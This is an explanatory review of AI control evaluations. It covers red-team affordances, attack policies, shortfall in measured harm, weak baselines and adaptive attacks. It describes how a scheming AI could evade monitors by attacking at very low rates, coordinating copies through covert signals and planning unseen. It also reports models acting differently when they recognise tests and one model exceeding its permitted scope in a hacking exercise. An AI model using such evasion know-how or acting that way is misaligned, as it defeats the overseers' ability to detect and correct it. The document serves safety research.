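# Conservative red-team affordances in AI control evaluations, and their use in rewards for safety research

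## Control evaluations and the problem of weak attacks

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to cause harm. Its main experimental method is the control evaluation, which tests whether safety measures prevent harm from an AI that the testers assume is working against them. Because nobody can yet establish a capable model's goals with confidence, the testers replace the model with a deliberately hostile stand-in and count how often its attacks succeed.

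A common setting is a company whose AI agents write and run code inside its own systems. A second AI model, the monitor, reads what each agent does and flags anything that looks dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such monitors for the companies that use them, checking whether they would flag an AI that completed a harmful objective instead of the user's request. *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* reports that AISI found weaknesses at both companies where it had run these tests, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

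### Red team, blue team and attack policy

The blue team designs the safety measures, including which actions the monitor reads and what happens after it flags one. The red team plays the AI and tries to cause harm despite those measures. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a human red team controls every untrusted model in the scenario. A model is untrusted if the developer cannot rule out that it is working against them. The red team replaces these models with what the post *extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* calls "adversarial substitutes" and leaves the trusted models, which are usually less capable, unchanged. The evaluation does not by itself justify classifying models as trusted or untrusted. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Cases* that a developer who treats a watchdog model as reliable needs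 a separate argument for its reliability.

Some designs add a judge. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure in which the red team first names a safety property that it thinks an AI could violate, together with an attack and an experiment to check it. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge then rules on the attack, the experiment and the seriousness of the violation before the red team runs anything. If the safety measures fail, the blue team changes them and a new round starts, until the red team has no proposal left that the judge accepts. Balesni and colleagues noted that nobody had tried this extensively. The procedure still shows that the two sides have to argue over what counts as a fair attack, and much of that argument is about what the red team may use.

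An affordance is anything the rules let the red team know, use or do. For example, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes two outside testers who had three weeks with the company's codebase, monitor prompts and engineers. Red teams usually get more affordances than a deployed AI would have, including time to plan and practise. This is conservative, meaning that it favours the attacker, so a defence that passes should also hold against a weaker attacker.

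The red team prepares an attack policy, the procedure or trained model that produces the attacks during the test, so its members do not have to write each one by hand. Redwood Research, which did much of the early work on AI control, explains in *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* that the red team can plan for as long as it likes, but the policy has to generate each harmful action on its own, in situations it has not met before.

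According to the same essay, the original AI control paper took this approach. The researchers built a scaffold, meaning software wrapped around a language model, that wrote code with hidden backdoors. Some of those backdoors got past every safety measure. The researchers used the share of the scaffold's code that got through, the attack success rate, as a conservative estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the defence was worthless.

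### How the question differs from an alignment test

An alignment test measures whether a model wants to cause harm, or at least whether it would if given the chance. Balesni and colleagues separate the two questions with a product of probabilities. They define "scheming" as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

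Alignment tests give evidence about the middle factor, and control evaluations give evidence about the last. Clymer and colleagues make the same distinction between control arguments, which concern what an AI is able to do under the safety measures, and trustworthiness arguments, which concern what it would do if it were able.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports an alignment test of four models, each acting as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The test found no confirmed case of sabotage. How reassuring this is depends on whether a model with bad intentions would have revealed them in the test. Balesni and colleagues list several reasons why it might not. The model could recognise the scenario as a test, or decide that the opportunity isn't worth the risk of discovery. It could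 also act on only one real opportunity in ten thousand, which a short test would probably miss.

A control evaluation largely avoids this problem because the red team builds the attack policy to attack. (A model used as the attacker might hold back on purpose, which is a separate problem.) A high attack success rate is therefore not evidence that the deployed model is hostile. A low rate may result from poor work by the red team, an innocent-looking explanation that does not arise in an alignment test.

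### The shortfall

The function h(a, d) gives the harm that attack policy a causes when defence d is in place. Harm can be any quantity the testers agree on, such as the attack success rate or the expected damage.

- H(d) is the worst harm any permitted attack can do to defence d: the largest value of h(a, d) over all the attack policies that the rules allow.
- Ĥ(d), read "H-hat", is the worst harm the red team found: the largest value over the policies it actually tried.

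The gap between them is the shortfall:

s(d) = H(d) − Ĥ(d)

If the testers measure harm without error, Ĥ(d) cannot exceed H(d), because every policy the red team tries is also a permitted one, and so the shortfall is never negative. Measurement error can make Ĥ(d) too high. Suppose the worst permitted attack succeeds 12% of the time, but the red team sees 15 successes in 100 attempts. The red team will then report a figure above the true maximum. This is more likely when it takes the highest of many noisy scores.

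The restriction to permitted attacks keeps H(d) meaningful. Some output would probably get past almost any defence. If the rules allowed a policy that simply recites that output, H(d) would be close to total harm for every defence and could not be used to compare them. Because a policy must work out its own actions, H(d) also reflects how reliably an attacker can find such outputs. H(d) therefore depends on the rules as well as the defence, and giving the red team more affordances can raise it even if the defence stays the same.

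An invented example has two defences and three permitted attack policies, and harm is the attack success rate. The red team thinks of the first two policies but misses the third.

| Attack policy | Tried by the red team? | Harm under d₁ | Harm under d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 5% | 8% |
| Second | Yes | 12% | 15% |
| Third | No | 30% | 16% |

For d₁ the red team reports Ĥ = 12% while H = 30%, a shortfall of 18 percentage points. For d₂ it reports 15% against a true 16%, a shortfall of 1 point. On the reported figures d₁ is the safer defence by 3 points. In fact it is the more dangerous one by 14. The arithmetic is general:

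H(d₁) − H(d₂) = [Ĥ(d₁) − Ĥ(d₂)] + [s(d₁) − s(d₂)] = −3 + 17 = 14

If both defences had the same shortfall, the test would still rank them correctly, although it would understate the danger of each. The ranking can be wrong if the shortfalls differ, and readers can't tell from the reported figures whether they do.

Real gaps can be at least as wide. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), AISI's red team tested one monitor against synthetic attacks generated by different attack policies. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the successful attacks, depending on the policy. A developer who had used only the mildest policy, under rules that also permitted the harshest, would have had a shortfall of at least 22.8 percentage points on that measure, and more if a stronger policy exists. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks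 resemble what a harmful agent would really do, so the 23% figure may not apply to deployment.

### The score as a reward

An automated safety researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and scores safety experiments with little human help. When it works on defences, the agent repeatedly proposes one, a test scores it, and the score either trains the agent or determines which proposals survive. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents of this general kind that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents propose training methods, a separate evaluator scores the resulting models on safety benchmarks, and a leaderboard ranks the methods. One of the benchmark suites covers jailbreaks,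 which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request, and its score is based on three fixed kinds of attack. These benchmarks are not control evaluations, but Chen and colleagues suggest that such agents could also improve control measures in the same way. The agent would then be rewarded for a low Ĥ(d), which it could achieve either by lowering H(d) or by widening s(d).

Published results show how much such a score can depend on the attack used. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an automated loop that retrains a model in rounds and keeps the update that most reduces the attack success rate, provided the model stays useful. One of the starting models, Safin-1, had an attack success rate of 0.25% on HarmBench, a standard benchmark, but 64.78% under X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several turns of conversation. The two tests use different sets of requests,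 so attack strength does not account for the whole difference.

The two tests also gave opposite results for A3, a rival training method. A3 moved Safin-1 from 0.25% to 1.00% on HarmBench, which looks slightly worse, and from 64.78% to 58.49% under X-Teaming, which looks better. The HarmBench change may well be chance, but a model that starts at 0.25% has almost no room to improve on that test. Zheng and colleagues kept X-Teaming out of training and used it as a check. Their own method lowered the rate to 43.40% under X-Teaming and left it at 0.25% on HarmBench.

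### Weak baselines

Machine-learning research has a longer record of a closely related fault, the weak baseline. A baseline is the existing method that a new one is compared with, and it is weak if it performs worse than it should. The best-known count is in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which reviewed work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics faster than conventional numerical methods do. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one, and two were doubtful. The search ended in April 2023, so these figures don't cover later work.

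McGreivy and Hakim considered a comparison fair if it matched methods at equal accuracy or equal running time and used an efficient conventional method for the problem. A conventional solver can trade accuracy for speed, so timing a very precise solver against a rough learned one unfairly favors the learned one. When they reran ten of the articles' results against stronger baselines, the conventional method won in seven. In another, an advantage of about a thousandfold shrank to sevenfold. Articles with strong baselines also tended to report smaller gains, so the largest reported gains were the least trustworthy. The reviewers attributed much of this to machine-learning researchers who did not know the numerical methods well, and to the many choices left to researchers in a field that rewards positive results.

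The practice continued after the review. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) examines a neighbouring field, in which software decides where to place material in a structure. The published timings for one learned method implied a speed-up of 134 times over the conventional algorithm. Running both released programs on the same machine reduced this to 78.6. Using an efficient version of the conventional algorithm reduced it to 18.6, and stopping that algorithm as soon as its design was as good as the learned one reduced it to about 3.5. Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after the runs, which gives the conventional algorithm its best case. In graph learning, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers analysed gave at least one baseline a score significantly below one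 already on record for the same method. The rate was lower for a set of benchmarks whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard.

### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

A weak attack can make a defence look good, just as a weak baseline can make a new method look good. In both cases, the people who choose the comparison may also want a good result. Balesni and colleagues make this point about control. Finding flaws delays deployment, so a red team that wants the system deployed has a reason not to search too hard.

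The two rules for fair baselines apply fairly well to control evaluations. The first, comparing with an efficient method, corresponds to testing against a strong attack. The second, comparing at equal accuracy, corresponds to comparing defences at equal usefulness. A defence that blocks nearly everything an agent does will show very little harm, just as a rough solver will run very fast. Zheng and colleagues include a rule of this second kind in their loop, which requires that an updated model still follow instructions and answer harmless requests.

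The remedy for weak baselines does not carry over to control evaluations. Anyone who doubts a claimed speed-up can take the released code, compare it with a better solver and publish the corrected figure. AI now does part of this work. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from articles in leading scientific journals. On 12 of the tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning method. They could score each baseline on a scale where a trivial predictor scores 0 and the published method scores 1. A control evaluation has no such upper reference point, because nobody knows H(d).

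To show that a method is faster than existing ones, a researcher only has to compare it with the best of them, and the result still holds for its time if someone invents a better method next year. A claim that a defence keeps harm below some level is broader, because it covers every attack the rules permit, including those nobody has thought of. Finding a stronger attack proves that the earlier red team fell short by at least the difference, but failing to find one does not show how far, if at all, it fell short. Balesni and colleagues concluded that the red team has to be better at subverting the safety measures than the AI it stands in for, and they knew of no reliable way to demonstrate that it is.

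## What the red team is given and what it is refused

The red team in a control evaluation has to outdo the AI it stands in for, so the rules give it an advantage. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, explained the reasoning in the organisation's essay on conservative assumptions. His work on control usually assumes seven things about the AI, each of which makes the defender's task harder.

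Shlegeris names three affordances that build some of these assumptions into a test. The red team may study the kind of inputs the AI will receive, practise against the trusted monitor and use game theory to calculate how often to attack. The other assumptions come from the basic rule of the game, which is that the red team trains an AI to follow whatever plan gives the best chance of a catastrophe.

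| Assumption about the AI | Affordance that implements it | Question the testers can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It consistently tries to defeat the safety measures | The red team builds an attack policy whose only aim is to cause harm | Does the model want to cause harm, and how steadily? |
| It is very good at strategy and can plan without leaving a readable trace | The red team plans for as long as it likes, out of the monitor's sight | How good a plan could the model make unseen? |
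| All its copies follow one strategy | The red team writes a single plan for every copy | Would separate copies settle on the same plan? |
| It knows exactly which safety measures are in use | The red team studies the defence and practises against the monitor | How much has the model learned or guessed about its safeguards? |
| It knows a lot about the inputs it will receive | The red team sees the distribution that the test inputs come from | How well can the model predict its future tasks? |
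| It can pick signals that its copies recognise and people miss | The red team chooses the signals in advance | Could the copies find a shared signal without agreeing on one? |
| It can act at a precise and very low rate, such as 0.01% | The red team calculates the best rate and builds it into the policy | Could the model choose such a rate and keep to it? |

A policy with constant hostile intent can still attack rarely. For example, it might attack on only 0.01% of its opportunities and behave well on the rest.

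### Planning and execution

The seven assumptions cover the AI's aims, knowledge and plan, but not how well it carries out the plan. The rules on execution are strict. The attack policy has to produce its own actions, and the red team knows what sort of task to expect but not which tasks will come up.

If the red team could see the test inputs, its members could prepare an attack on each one by hand and store those attacks in the policy. The score would then reflect what people can do with weeks of preparation. Suppose a policy succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks that the red team used to tune it, but on only 12 of 100 new ones. The 12% is the better guide to a deployed AI, which would also have to adapt its plan to unfamiliar tasks.

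The test therefore measures skill at execution. If the testers assumed unlimited skill as well, the AI would always find an output that gets past the safety measures. H(d) would then be near its maximum for every defence, and the only decision left would be whether to use the AI at all.

Shlegeris acknowledges that some people who worry about AI prefer a more cautious policy, under which nobody would build or deploy a very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers intended. He considers control less cautious but more achievable in the political situation he expects. He also limits the method to AIs that are not vastly more capable than people. A strongly superhuman model might find the successful action every time, and no red team could build a policy to match it.

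Planning and execution are not fully separate. Shlegeris worries about red teams that search automatically for a pattern that fools a model on almost any task, then teach the attack policy to use it. Hiding the test inputs does not prevent this, because the pattern does not depend on them. The policy may then be much more capable than a real AI would be, so testers have to decide separately whether such searches count as legitimate planning. The policy also does some planning during execution, since it has to judge for itself whether its current task offers a good opportunity to attack.

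Shlegeris came to think that "control evaluation" was a poor name for these tests, because people use "control" both for the general aim of keeping the chance of catastrophe low if an AI is scheming and for this one way of testing. He suggested "black-box plan-conservative control evaluations" instead. The name is clumsy but accurate, because the conservatism applies to the plan.

### Could an AI have these traits?

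Conservative assumptions can be far-fetched, so Shlegeris also argues that real AIs could have these traits while control measures are still useful. Researchers have since measured several of these traits.

Of the red team's affordances, knowledge of the safety measures is the most plausible for a real model to have. News reports and published papers describe such measures, and models are trained on both. A company may also train its models on its own software and internal affairs to make them more useful. Some measures are visible in use, and a capable model could infer others from what a sensible developer would do. Shlegeris compares the assumption that the red team knows the measures to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

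Recent models seem to read their situation well, although recognising a test is easier than knowing how the monitor works. Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), found that in 43% of transcripts the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment that took a task that tempted the model to cheat and added one line saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

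Hidden strategising once looked like a bolder assumption, because language models usually do their long reasoning in writing, where a monitor can read it. To plan in secret, a model would have to think within a single forward pass (the computation that produces one small piece of text) or use some other channel that people cannot read. Shlegeris thinks such planning requires only a modest amount of thought. He estimates that, for the control techniques he expects developers to use, someone with an IQ of 140 who knows mathematics and game theory can often find a near-optimal strategy in less than an hour.

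AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a set mathematics problem is different from planning an attack, but 40 minutes is not far from the hour that Shlegeris had in mind.

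Shlegeris is much less sure about shared signals. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that separate players converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. An attacker needs Schelling points that stand out to its copies but not to people. Shlegeris expects vastly superhuman AIs to find such points, but he doesn't know whether an AI as capable as a top human expert would. Developers could probably train a model to do this, though there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce the skill. The copies might also be able to coordinate using one very short message, such as a password.

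Current models are good at the easier version of this task. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models questions on which players win by choosing the same answer without talking. The models often matched or beat people, though they did worse where the natural choice depended on culture, and longer reasoning did not help. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) added secrecy. One copy of a model wrote descriptions of two words, and an isolated second copy had to work out which word was the target. A pair of words counted as a success only if the second copy got it right both ways round, which guessing achieves 25% of the time.

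With no need for secrecy, five of the seven models succeeded on more than 90% of pairs. When the first copy had to avoid obvious signals, six of the seven fell to between 9% and 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 96%, or 92% if the pairs that a checking model flagged count as failures. The checker was a small model looking only for blatant signals, and both copies knew the rules of the game, so deployed copies might do much worse. But the results differ too widely between models for a developer to safely infer one model's ability from another's. Copies also coordinated better with each other than with different models. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites work by Hayler and colleagues that agrees with this.

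Precise low rates matter because testers can check only a sample of what a model does. If a model attacks with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others, and testers check m occasions, the chance that they see at least one attack is

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With 1,000 checks, a model that attacks 1% of the time is almost certain to be caught. A model that attacks 0.01% of the time has only a 9.5% chance of being caught, but it would still attack about 100 times in a million uses.

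*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026), which uses this formula, describes an experiment in which models tried to take a harmless marked action at set rates. The best models matched rates below 1 in 100,000 when the prompt contained a source of randomness, and some matched rates below 1 in 10,000 without one. When models had to work out the right rate, none succeeded without a source of randomness or a hint to create one. Success also required written reasoning, which a monitor could have read. The models were therefore better at following a low attack rate than at planning one, and under the rules of a control evaluation the red team does the planning.

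Constant intent has the weakest support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope and affected real people and organisations. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured how much of a model's error comes from random variation and how much from consistent bias. They found that the random share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, and they expect future AIs to cause something like industrial accidents more often than to pursue a bad goal steadily.

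Neither result rules out a steady attacker. A model that deliberately attacks on a few occasions also looks erratic from outside, and *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) notes that a perfectly coherent model can vary its output. The most capable models scored well on that paper's test for contradictory answers, but this does not prove them coherent.

Shlegeris doubts that most of the risk comes from situations with all seven traits, and he thinks the earliest dangerous AIs may well lack some of them. He pictures scheming AIs with important weaknesses coming first, then AIs that fit the assumptions, and finally AIs far too powerful for control. Training against scheming could speed up the move to the second stage, because it will remove clumsy schemers more readily than skilful ones.

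### Why not measure the traits instead?

Testers could in principle measure each trait and give the red team only the advantages the model has. Shlegeris doubts they could do this well. To measure a possibly hostile model's ability at a task, testers train it on examples and see how well it then performs. Too little training can fail to reveal an ability the model is hiding, and too much can teach it an ability it never had. Testers can guard against the second mistake only if the task comes in many varieties, so they can train on some and test on others.

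The planning traits mostly lack the variety found in writing subtly faulty code. A neural network can easily represent a rule such as "do this with probability 0.01%", so training a model to keep to a rate will probably work, but success is little evidence of what the model could do before. Training a model to pick shared signals could likewise teach it the skill. Defeating control measures may take only a few insights, and once the model had learned them, testers would have nothing new to try. Shlegeris suggests partial remedies, such as measuring similar abilities or plotting the trend from one model to the next. He expects testers to have to guess from a model's general ability unless research advances a good deal.

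Most of the measurements from 2026 rely on prompting, so they record what a model does when asked and may understate what it can do. In *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, GPT-5 Mini had a target rate of 0.1% for taking an action on a coding task. It took the action 5.67% of the time without a hint and 0.15% of the time with a short one. A tester who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model could not attack rarely enough to escape notice.

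An upper bound would be more useful to a defender. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the length of the longest computation that Google's Gemma 3 models can complete without readable intermediate steps. The bound follows from the network's design, so a model cannot lower it by pretending to be weak. However, it concerns only the length of the computation. A low enough bound might rule out elaborate secret planning, but a high one would not settle whether the model can do it.

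### A simple game

Once testers assume the traits, the evaluation becomes a simple contest. A developer who is allowed to argue that some of the assumptions are false can go wrong in many more ways, on purpose or by accident.

Suppose a model has all seven traits, and a developer runs one experiment on each, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly showing that the trait is absent. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The developer might then build a safety argument on that one result in good faith.

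The same simplicity would suit a regulator, who could specify a procedure in advance and would not have to judge evidence that only specialists can interpret. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes that US defence, intelligence and standards bodies adopt control evaluations. The evaluations would require evidence that the human red team was at least as good at subverting the safety measures as a misaligned AI could be, and that the measures would probably work as well in the real world as in the test. Conservative assumptions make it easier to defend the claim that the red team can plan as well as a misaligned AI, but the red team still has to build a policy that is as skilful as the AI at carrying out those plans.

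### What the assumptions cost

The assumptions make safety measures that exploit an AI's weaknesses look less effective. Shlegeris names three that he would not want to lose: having one untrusted model watch another, looking for warning signs in a model's internal activity, and testing its behaviour before deployment. An untrusted watcher is cheap to run and might work very well if the models cannot collude, or do not always try to, but it will score poorly in a test that assumes perfect coordination.

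The formula above shows how much an evaluation can undervalue behavioural testing. If a model cannot attack less often than 1% of the time, 1,000 checks are almost certain to detect an attack. But in an evaluation that lets the red team set the rate at 0.01%, the same checks appear to have only a 9.5% chance of detecting one.

Shlegeris would spend most of his effort under the conservative assumptions, then use his judgement to raise his estimate of such measures. That seems sensible for setting research priorities but less satisfactory in a safety argument, because nobody has a rule for how much to add. The simple game was appealing because it left little room for such adjustments.

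Working out the AI's best strategy can also take a lot of effort. In one study that Shlegeris describes, the researchers needed a complicated numerical method running on GPUs to find the rate at which an AI should attack. He considers it basically absurd to think that an AI would solve the same problem by reasoning alone.

Experiments on much easier games support him. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a two-player guessing game in which one player should choose between two options with equal probability, even when the prize for one of them rises. At the highest prize, the models chose the higher-paying option at least 95% of the time when they reasoned first, and an opponent who noticed could profit from it. People behaved similarly in an earlier experiment. With a random-number tool, the models could follow odds set by someone else, but most still chose exploitable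 strategies of their own. The three commercial models were not their makers' strongest, so stronger models may do better.

Shlegeris replies that testers have to assume something about the AI's strategy, and that he knows of no assumption as principled, or as hard to distort by accident, as the best strategy available. This is a good reply if the red team can find that strategy. If it can't, it has to use an approximation, and the reported harm may then be lower than H(d). Part of the shortfall would come from the planning, which the testers had meant to make as strong as possible.

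He has no comparable reply about which models to trust, and he suspects that the idea of a "trusted" model is not robust enough to rely on when control becomes important. Soto (2025), an AISI researcher, describes the same difficulty in the talk *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*. Some models are so small that testers can be sure they are not coherently and competently misaligned, and the red team should leave those alone, but nobody has drawn a clear line between them and the rest. Soto also wants a realistic upper limit on the abilities of the red team's AI, because defending against an impossibly strong attacker costs money.

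Wrongly trusting a model can cancel much of the conservatism in the rest of the evaluation. If the testers misclassify a monitor as trusted, the red team is not allowed to make it hostile, and the evaluation will miss every attack that depends on the monitor's cooperation.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* is more pessimistic about the whole procedure. Its author once believed that a procedure could take a red team, a defence and some computing power and produce a reliable limit on risk, but gave up that belief after working through a detailed plan for a control evaluation with Shlegeris and AISI. Testers make assumptions at every step, starting with the choice of tasks, because a test cannot reveal an attack that none of its tasks make possible. Real AIs might also carry out strategies over longer periods than any test can simulate. Conservative assumptions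 about planning reduce the number of such judgements, but many remain.

### About half of the research

Shlegeris concluded that about half of AI control research should use these assumptions. He also wanted work on earlier, weaker models, where dropping some of the assumptions is more reasonable.

A year before the essay, he had been keener on the method, largely because its conservative assumptions would make safety cases easy for outsiders to check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. But he had come to think that companies were unlikely to produce such arguments. Strong regulation looked less likely to him, at least if AI that makes top experts obsolete arrives within four years, and all the AI companies considered this degree of caution too expensive. If AI surpasses human abilities within five years, he thought there was a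 more than 50% chance that no leading company would follow a plan that clear evidence shows would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. The messiness over trust had also made the method look less simple than he first thought.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a list of about 40 measures, none of which seemed hard, that together would probably remove much of the problem. He had come to expect that companies would have the time or appetite to carry out far fewer of them than he once thought. He mainly doubted whether anyone would demand clear evidence that the risk of an AI takeover was below 1%. If governments or companies did, he thought it would be reasonable to make developers accept every assumption on the list.

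## Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence

Control evaluations let the red team study the defence, following a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The third was that users could easily change the key, the secret value that sets the cipher for a particular group of correspondents. Under the second requirement, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, designers may keep their method secret but must judge it as if the enemy had a copy.

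There are practical reasons to assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering among the ways an enemy can learn a system's design. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, argues more generally that any secret can be the point where security fails, so a system should have few secrets and its users should be able to replace them easily. A leaked cipher design is harder to replace than a leaked key, because somebody has to invent a new cipher rather than just choose another key.

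The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), made the same assumption, now called Shannon's maxim, that the enemy knows the system. He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know it, and replied that designers can count uncertainty about the method as part of the key. For example, a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. If the enemy also has to guess which of three ciphers of that size is in use, the number of possibilities only triples. Shannon also argued that the assumption is pessimistic, and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because the enemy will probably discover the system. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent discovers a player's strategy.

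### The order of moves

Machine-learning researchers adopted this assumption when they tried to protect image classifiers from deliberate tampering. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, a statement of the conditions under which the defence should hold, including what the attacker may know and do. In a control evaluation, the list of affordances sets these limits for the red team.

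With a static attack the order is reversed, because the attack already exists when the designers choose their defence. Suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence stops one attack completely but lets the other succeed 60% of the time. If the attacker has to choose first, the designers pick the defence that stops that attack and report a success rate of 0%. If the designers have to choose first, the attacker picks the other attack and succeeds 60% of the time, whichever defence they chose. In the notation used earlier, where h(a, d) is the harm that attack policy a does to defence d:

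max over a of [min over d of h(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of h(a, d)]

The attacker moves first on the left side of the inequality, and the defender moves first on the right. The inequality holds for any set of attacks and defences. Few designers would exploit the order of moves as blatantly as in the example, but repeatedly adjusting a defence until it scores well on a fixed benchmark can have a similar effect.

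Each change to the defence needs to be tested with a new attack. If the blue team repairs a weakness and the old attack then fails, this shows only that the repair works against that attack. It doesn't show that H(d), the worst harm that any permitted attack can do, has fallen, because the attacker has not yet responded to the new version. Athalye and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to end with an adaptive attack on the final version, which they compare to testing a model on data held back from its training. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. They found that small adaptations to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on their static tests.

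### Choosing the worst attack case by case

A red team with several attacks can summarise its results in two ways. It can report the average for its best single attack, or it can take the best attack for each case and average those results. If h(a, d, x) is the harm that attack a does to defence d on case x, and there are n cases, the two figures are:

Best single attack = max over a of [(1/n) Σₓ h(a, d, x)]

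Best attack for each case = (1/n) Σₓ [max over a of h(a, d, x)]

Athalye and colleagues recommend the second. In this invented example, 1 means that the attack succeeded and 0 that it failed.

| Case | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Best attack for the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

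The best single attack is A, at 60%, while choosing the best attack for each case gives 80%. The case-by-case figure can never be lower, because the best attack on each case does at least as well as A. The two figures are equal only if a single attack is best, or tied for best, on every case.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also prefer the case-by-case figure, though they say the two are often close in practice. The case-by-case figure prevents a common problem where one defence looks better against attack X and another against attack Y, so nobody can say which is stronger.

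The case-by-case figure can overstate an attacker's success in a control evaluation. Someone with full access to an image classifier can try every attack in private and then use one that works. An AI agent inside a company usually can't rehearse on its real task, so its attack policy has to pick an attack without knowing whether it will work. The best policy that picks one of these three attacks for each task would succeed between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on how well it can tell which attack suits each task.

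Luck can also push the case-by-case figure up. If ten attacks each succeed at random on 10% of tries, at least one will succeed on about 65% of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰), though an attacker with only one try per case would succeed on 10%. Athalye and colleagues had to deal with chance when they attacked defences that use randomness. For two of these defences, they also reported results under a stricter rule that counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

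### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to misclassify it, such as a photograph that looks normal to a person but gets the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against such inputs, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences looked strong because they disrupted the calculations that standard attacks rely on, but the models were still vulnerable. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model stated in each paper.

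Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, kept 47% accuracy under attack. A newer defence added a special image encoding to adversarial training and kept 80% under its designers' own attack. Under the attack by Athalye and colleagues, it kept only 30%, less than adversarial training alone, so the encoding had apparently made the model weaker.

Carlini and colleagues turned such experiences into advice in their 2019 paper. They wrote that once a defence seems to work, its designers should try as hard as they can to break it. Running published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because the inventors of those attacks tuned them against older defences. Testing a model only with the attack used to train it will probably overstate its strength. Carlini and colleagues included a long checklist but warned against following it blindly, since a completely ineffective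 defence could probably pass every item. They also counted only one paper re-testing earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

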